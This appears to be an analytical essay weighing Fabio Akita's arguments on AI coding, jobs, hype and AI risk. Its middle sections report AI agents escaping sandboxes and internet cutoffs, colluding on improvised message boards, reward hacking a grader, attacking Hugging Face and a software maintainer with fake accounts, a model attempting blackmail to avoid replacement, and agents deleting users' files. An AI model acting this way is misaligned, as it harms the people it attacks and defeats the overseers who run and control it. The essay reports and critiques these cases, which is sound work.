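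|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95 | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 13% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 93 | 28% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 91 | 27% |

The two columns measure different things. Akita gives partial credit for building a new application and usually runs each model in its maker's own harness. The Fizzy test counts successes in an existing codebase and runs all models in one harness, which may have hurt Kimi K3 in particular. But two models that tied in Akita's test were far apart in the Fizzy test, so a score in the nineties is a poor guide to how a model will do on a company's existing code. Akita himself warns that his test doesn't measure work on a "fifteen-year-old monolith". Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since September.

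In the Fizzy results, an attempt by GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort cost $6.63 on average, according to the leaderboard in Ruby on Rails' *Rails and AI*. At a 53 percent success rate, that is about $12 for each completed request. This is very little compared with a programmer's wages, but somebody still has to check which attempts failed.

### Who loses their job?

Akita bases his argument about jobs on that need for checking. In the English version of the February 2026 post, he says that AI would never replace "programmers LIKE ME". By his account, people who saw only clips think he said it would never replace any programmer. He expects AI to replace weak programmers and anyone who does high-volume, low-value work, starting with front-end specialists. As a precedent, he cites the 1990s job of typing new websites into a catalog by hand, which search engines made unnecessary.

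Akita also says that people blame AI for an older problem. In his account, a programming bubble began around 2014, short courses promised beginners a Google salary, the pandemic inflated hiring further, and the bubble burst with the big technology layoffs of late 2022. ChatGPT appeared at about the same time, so it could not have caused the layoffs.

Akita tells companies that a senior programmer must specify what the LLM should write, review all of it, rewrite some of it and look for bugs the LLM missed. He also advises them to keep hiring juniors, because someone has to replace the seniors when they leave or retire. He admits he doesn't fully know how juniors will learn once LLMs do the simple tasks that used to train them.

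By September, Akita's emphasis was very different. In "Stop Making Excuses and Ship More!", he argues that the best LLMs make fewer mistakes than most human developers, and that the only real excuse left for delaying a release is one's own review bureaucracy. This doesn't strictly contradict what he said in February, since a company can automate most of its checks and leave the final decision to a person, as he recommends for open-source projects. But the jobs argument depends on how much work is left for that person. If one senior can now approve what ten people used to write and review, companies may need fewer seniors as well.

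In February Akita gave the bugs that LLMs miss as a reason to employ senior programmers. The v4 benchmark weakens that argument, because it tests models on spotting planted vulnerabilities and the leaders now score above 90. Some models still fail badly, including one with 397 billion parameters that let an administrator backdoor through. Publicly catalogued vulnerabilities are also easier to recognize than a mistake in one company's business rules. Still, LLMs are becoming able to do part of code review.

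### What the employment data show

Studies from 2026 give Akita some support. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reported that youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure.

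The Canadian result fits Akita's view that something other than AI caused much of the decline. The American and French results are harder to interpret because programming is one of the occupations most exposed to AI, so a burst programming bubble would look like an effect of AI in the data. But the same three American researchers found in an earlier paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), that computer occupations alone did not explain the gap for young workers. The bubble therefore probably explains only part of the decline.

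These studies also group workers by age rather than by ability, as Akita does. A 23-year-old who can't get a first job may be an excellent programmer whom nobody has trained yet. If AI is causing part of the gap, companies are cutting the hiring that Akita tells them to keep, and the shortage of senior programmers he warns about would show up only years later.

The Remote Labor Index tests more directly whether AI can do a whole job without an expert guiding it. It gives agents real paid freelance projects, many of them outside programming, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the test, reported 2.5 percent for the best agent. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Agents still fail most of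 the projects, and Akita is right that somebody has to specify the work, since each project comes with a brief written by a client. But his February prediction that what LLMs deliver "isn't going to change much" looks wrong.

### "Programmers like me"

Akita's central prediction is hard to test because of how he describes the programmers it covers. In the English version of his reply to critics, he says that programmers like him are the ones who can decide what AIs cannot decide now and never will. If that is the definition, no evidence could disprove the prediction, because any programmer AI replaced would not have counted as one of them.

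He could instead define the group by something that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as having at least ten years' experience and specifying and reviewing software for a living. Then one could count how many such people companies employ in 2031 and what they earn. If their numbers collapsed while companies kept producing more software, the prediction would be false.

Researchers could get an answer sooner by giving the same requests and the same agent to experienced programmers and to product managers who can't program, then comparing the defects in what they ship. Akita wrote in April that people get different results from LLMs because of how they talk to them, but his 500 hours can't settle the question because they all come from one expert. The Fizzy test covers part of it. Its agents worked from a product manager's wording, and the best one succeeded about half the time. If that rate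 approached 100 percent, it would be hard to argue that such work needs a senior programmer to specify it.

### Did Akita change sides?

Akita's enthusiasm for AI in early 2026 led listeners to accuse him of giving in to it. He replied on 24 February that he had used it for coding since early 2023, including for a video that year in which he wrote programs in 16 languages in 16 days. He said his critics had watched podcast clips that included his attacks on AGI predictions but left out his repeated statements that he liked the tools.

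This is a good answer to the charge that he used to hate AI. But he goes too far in adding that everything he said in his last videos and on the podcasts still holds. He says that until 2025 LLMs made too many mistakes for him to recommend them to amateurs for daily use, and that in 2026 they improved enough for him to stop checking every step. He changed his verdict, which was reasonable because the tools had changed.

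Akita quotes his critics without naming them, so it's hard to judge how many there were or whether they made better arguments than the ones he answers. There is clearer evidence that people in the Brazilian industry pay attention to his tests. LUA Vision, the company behind Genesys PI, contacted him on LinkedIn to offer access to its model. After his first test, the company fixed bugs in its service, and when he reran the benchmark, the cost had dropped by 85 percent.

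Another Brazilian blogger, Adolfo Neto (2026), doubts that these tools are efficient. In *'IA' na Engenharia de Software (ES) é a 'técnica' mais ineficiente*, he asks whether LLMs and their harnesses are the least efficient thing that has ever happened in software engineering. Akita considers them the most efficient way to produce about 90 percent of the instructions that computers need. The answer depends on whether one counts time and human labor or tokens. In Akita's July benchmark, Claude Opus 5 built an excellent chat application in 78 minutes with almost no human labor, but used 56.8 million tokens.

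## How does Akita answer warnings about AI risk and claims made to sell AI?

Akita opened his 13 June 2025 appearance on the Brazilian podcast Flow with three things he considered nonsense. He later listed them as the "hysteria" around a report called AI 2027, Sam Altman's claim that OpenAI was very close to AGI, and stories about AI models planning to kill their owners, which he calls "fanfics".

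AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* predicts that superhuman AI will change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. The group calls its scenario a best guess, informed by trends, wargames and expert feedback. In it, a fictional American company builds agents that can do AI research, and each generation helps to build the next one faster. Because training rewards the agents for succeeding and for seeming honest, they acquire goals that nobody intended and learn to hide them. The company finds signs of this but fears losing a race with China. The scenario has two endings, one in which the company carries on and the AIs eventually kill almost everyone, and another in which it slows down and keeps control of the AIs.

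Akita answered by explaining tokens and arguing that LLMs can't become AGI without a new discovery, so there would be nothing to take over the world. This would stop the scenario at its first step if LLMs couldn't do AI research. But that step only needs agents that speed up research, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that they already do. The later steps, in which agents hide their goals and people lose control, are much more speculative, and Akita's explanation of tokens doesn't settle whether they would happen.

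The word "fanfic" fairly described some of the evidence in June 2025. Three weeks before the interview, Anthropic had described a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked for an invented company. The model read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and it usually tried blackmail. Researchers had written the scenario and left the model few other options. In 2026, however, agents attacked real organizations during tests, and nobody had scripted those attacks.

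### Does an AI need hands?

In his September 2026 post on AkitaOnRails, Akita argues that software has no arms or legs, so it can't destroy humanity unless somebody connects it to a weapon, a power grid or a bank account. His example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that secretly destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian plant for years. People wrote it, aimed it at the plant and smuggled it in. Akita accepts that once a system has such a connection, it may be too late to shut it down, so he holds whoever made the connection responsible.

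This is a sensible view of who is to blame, but it offers little reassurance about safety, because companies connect agents to more systems every month. Software can do damage without AGI or consciousness, as Stuxnet did. The argument also depends on people knowing what their software can reach, and OpenAI did not know this in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, which runs the main website where developers share AI models and datasets, announced a break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, which reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with public models and didn't know whose agents they were.

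The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could break into software, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had cut off their internet access and meant them to work separately. The agents got around both restrictions, shared their discoveries on improvised message boards and looked for help with their tasks on other companies' systems. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents posted about. Most agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. It didn't, so attacking Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

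Akita calls this reward hacking and says human security errors made it possible. He has seen small cases of it, and in August he voided a Gemini model's first run in his benchmark for cheating. OpenAI also names reward hacking as a main cause, and its report supports much of what Akita says about negligence. The company had not applied its usual safeguards to the test. When it later gave the model the instructions and harness that ChatGPT customers get, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. If OpenAI's monitoring system had been running, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

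Staff also missed warnings. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff let the evaluation continue. *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026) recounts that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. OpenAI found out three days later that the intrusion came from its own agents.

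Akita goes too far in writing that "every enabling step in this story was a human decision". The agents found and combined flaws that nobody had known about, and those flaws weren't decisions in any ordinary sense. His claim that the agents went to fetch the answer key is also wrong about most of them. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate their behavior with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that most of the attackers wanted to learn about the scorer so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents communicated with each other and 700 took part in the attack. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained commands disguised as other commands.

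Cotra, who disagrees with Akita, accepts that the agents were cheating on a test but still calls the incident a major warning shot. The chance that an agent does damage is roughly the chance that it tries something harmful times the chance that the controls around it fail. Akita wants better controls. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, also want agents that don't try to do harm. As models get better at finding unknown flaws, controls will fail more often even if the staff are just as careful, so Akita's diagnosis is no reason to worry less.

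Cotra's own conclusion is harder to defend. She thinks that, compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, and that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. But there is no way to measure "halfway". The agents also got in each other's way, misjudged the grader and made little effort to hide from people. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. Their teamwork was alarming because they were supposed to have no contact at all, but it was far from a plan to seize power.

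### The British case

A second incident that month makes the two causes easier to tell apart. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 of 43 runs in which the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organizations. In the worst one, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed.

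People clearly played a part here, which explains how the model could reach the maintainer but not why it tried to deceive that person. The fake accounts also weaken Akita's argument about hands, because a system without hands can try to persuade a person to act for it.

AISI tightened its security and then investigated the model's behavior as a separate problem. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The model's suspicion was correct in the replays, since they were simulations, but it had reasoned the same way in July, when the maintainer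 was real.

Anthropic found the same habit in its own tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models were told they had no internet access but broke into real systems because someone had misconfigured the test. Anthropic blames the models' recklessness and their "biased reasoning" about evidence that they were online. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Akita could fairly cite that as a sign that such behavior is rare, although most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity for it. Milder cases are more common. By May, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents at four companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026).

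### Akita's backups

Akita takes the everyday version of this risk seriously. In July 2026, two programmers reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had wiped most of a Mac and the system files of a test machine. In *How Do I Protect Myself From My Agents Deleting My Stuff?* (2026), Akita replies that no agent had deleted a file against his wishes in five months of almost daily use, including the last two months, when he let them run commands without asking permission.

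He suspects vague instructions. But in the Mac case, by his own account, an agent filled in the wrong folder name, which was the agent's mistake. His clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even if an agent had a 2 percent chance of destroying something each day, a user would have about a 5 percent chance of going 150 days without an accident. At a thousandth of that daily rate, a million daily users would still have about 20 accidents a day.

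His precautions are good ones, and they don't depend on knowing the rate:

- **Isolation.** He runs risky sessions inside ai-jail, his own tool, which gives the agent the current project folder and hides the rest of the user's files, including passwords and keys.
- **Snapshots.** His file system, BTRFS, regularly records the state of the disk. A snapshot takes up almost no space at first because it stores only what changes afterwards, and he can restore a deleted folder in minutes.
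- **Backups.** Every night a program copies his files to a separate storage device, since snapshots disappear if the disk dies.

Akita says companies should never give agents access to production, the live systems customers use. Agents can write and test changes on a copy, and a named person then decides whether to release them.

Isolation is the weakest of these layers. Later in July, Akita reported that one of ai-jail's features gave any agent full control of the machine, and he turned that feature off by default. OpenAI's isolation failed too. Backups help even when the other layers fail, and Akita rightly concludes, "Never run anything in production that you can't recover from." People who warn about extinction apply the same rule to a case where no backup exists.

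### Who has to prove it?

Akita answers warnings about AI risk with the burden-of-proof argument he also uses against companies selling AGI. In a June 2025 post on AkitaOnRails, he compares "you can't prove AGI won't exist" to the same argument about unicorns. But his own claim that there is "no possible path" to AGI from current knowledge needs proof just as much.

Most people who warn about AI risk also claim less than Akita's comparison suggests. Someone who wants a bridge closed doesn't have to prove that it will fall. A precaution is worth taking if the chance of harm times the size of the harm outweighs its drawbacks. With eight billion people alive, even a 0.1 percent chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10 percent within the next decade.

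Akita could reasonably answer that nobody has a reliable method for producing that 10 percent. If a big enough harm could justify any precaution, people would have to take everyone who predicts doom seriously. So those who warn owe evidence, though not proof. The July incidents are evidence that agents sometimes break out and deceive people to finish a task, but they are much weaker evidence about extinction.

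Akita also compares today's fear of AI to the fear of the millennium bug. The world spent about $300 billion to prevent a computer collapse, and none came. He concedes in an appendix that the spending was part of the reason, which makes the bug a poor example of a false alarm.

### Hinton, LeCun and Penrose

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize the main method for training neural networks, is the best-known scientist warning about AI. Akita argues that Hinton's past work doesn't make his predictions true, and that anyone who relies on authority must also believe Yann LeCun and Roger Penrose. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks current models won't get near AGI. Penrose, a Nobel laureate in physics, has argued since the 1980s that no computation can produce consciousness.

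This works well against people who simply quote Hinton, but it doesn't help Akita's own case. If Penrose is right that no computer can achieve human understanding, a new design won't bring AGI either, yet Akita thinks a discovery could come in two years. A system also doesn't need consciousness to break into a server.

By September, Akita was appealing to authority himself. He quotes LeCun, who calls the existential panic "complete nonsense", and Andrew Ng, who compares it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He adds that people who understand the subject aren't desperate. But Bengio understands it and is very worried. LeCun's reasons deserve more attention than the quotation. According to Akita, they are that current models lack persistent memory, planning and contact with the physical world. The agents in July got around the lack of persistent memory by leaving notes for one another,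 and they worked together for days.

Akita makes a similar appeal to expertise in his motto that "Your excitement about AI is inversely proportional to your knowledge about AI". Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found, in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it, partly because it seems magical to them. But in the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 47 percent of experts were more excited than concerned about AI, against 11 percent of the public. Many of those experts earn their living from AI, which may explain part of the gap. The motto still fails as a general rule, and Akita is a counterexample, since he knows a lot about AI and uses AI tools every day.

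### Who gains from fear?

Akita's favorite argument is that the people making these claims have a financial interest in them. In 2025 he compared believing an AI chief executive to believing a drug dealer about cocaine. The comparison fits boasts better than warnings, since sellers don't usually advertise that their product is dangerous. In September 2026 he argued that frightening claims also help AI companies by making their products seem powerful, which raises a company's value before it sells shares. He said such claims also invite regulation that small competitors can't afford. He suspects that companies turned to frightening claims because they had run out of new capabilities to show.

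Akita is at his best when answering claims made to sell AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, declared that AGI had arrived, some months after accepting a podcast host's definition of AGI as an AI that could build a billion-dollar company. OpenAI's Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" while admitting that everyone defines AGI differently.

Akita's other example is OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. In 2025 he wrote that OpenAI could stop sharing its technology with Microsoft once it reached AGI, so arguments about the word were really negotiations. In 2026 he added that, according to press reports, the contract defined AGI as a system able to earn about $100 billion in profit. He described the older deal fairly, but the companies announced new terms in October 2025. These extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032, including models built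 after AGI, and gave an independent panel the job of checking any declaration of AGI. Under these terms, Brockman's remark couldn't have ended Microsoft's access in the way Akita described.

A motive for making a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. Huang, who calls the talk of doom "complete nonsense", also profits when people believe him. Akita quotes him approvingly but notes the irony.

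Akita's harder challenge is to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who asked in September for slower AI development. Akita replies that anyone who truly believed AI could kill everyone would stop building it. That doesn't follow, because a company may think that its rivals would carry on without it and that only a joint slowdown would help. But this reasoning is also very convenient for a company that wants to keep selling, and Akita is right that an agreement among market leaders raises antitrust problems, which Amodei's essay acknowledges. A company's sacrifices are better evidence of what it believes than its statements are. OpenAI reported in August that it had paused some training and was still holding back its largest planned run, at significant cost.

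### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Hubinger publicly agreed and said Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Akita called the resignation a performance. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*), but Akita argued that he gave up nothing he already owned and kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

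Akita also suspects a coordinated campaign, though he writes that he has no proof. He relies on David Sacks, a White House adviser who favors deregulation. Sacks alleges that three advocacy groups spread the posts within fifteen minutes and that the *Wall Street Journal* published its story before them. Akita says the groups share a funder, Jaan Tallinn, but the grant records he cites cover only two of them, Encode and the AI Futures Project. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Tallinn had led its first big investment round. These financial links don't show that anyone planned the resignation, and the posts attacked a company he had invested in.

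Coxon denied on Fox News that he had worked with any third parties. The website Pirate Wires then published an email in which a communications agency was trying to book him for interviews, and neither he nor the agency answered the site's questions. The email dates from the day after the posts, so it is at least as consistent with an agency pursuing a suddenly famous man as with a plot. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, also alleges an organized media strategy but thinks Coxon's fear is sincere. There could be both a media strategy and sincere fear, but we can't judge how dangerous AI is from either.

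### The bubble

Akita expects the AI boom to end as the internet boom did around 2001, when companies that hoped for easy money went bankrupt and investors lost fortunes, but the internet kept growing. He uses this comparison to answer people who think calling AI a bubble means calling it useless.

The neural networks of the 1960s are an older precedent. Enthusiasts expected great things of the perceptron, a simple network that outputs yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold b. It cannot learn to output yes only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. To output no for (0, 0), b must be at least 0. To output yes for (1, 0) and (0, 1), w₁ and w₂ must each exceed b, so their sum exceeds 2b and therefore b, and the network also outputs yes for (1, 1). Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published this and other limits in 1969, and interest faded. Networks with more layers don't have this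 limit, and interest returned once researchers had a good way to train them. The history supports Akita's view that progress can wait on a discovery, but it should also make him careful about declaring a whole approach finished.

The bubble has not burst so far. Akita's September post cites reports that value OpenAI and Anthropic at around $1 trillion each, and Nvidia agreed that month to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Altman said it would be "an ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to go public, but Anthropic filed an amended prospectus in November. Deals like these are common in both bubbles and lasting booms, so profits would be more informative. At 25 times yearly profit, a company worth $1 trillion has to earn $40 billion a year.

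Akita doesn't say when the crash will come or how large it would have to be, so any slump in the next twenty years could count as proving him right. He could fix that by predicting, for instance, that OpenAI and Anthropic will lose more than half their combined value by the end of 2029. He also ties the crash to his belief that LLMs have stopped improving, but a crash could happen even if they keep improving, just as internet connections kept getting faster throughout the dot-com collapse.
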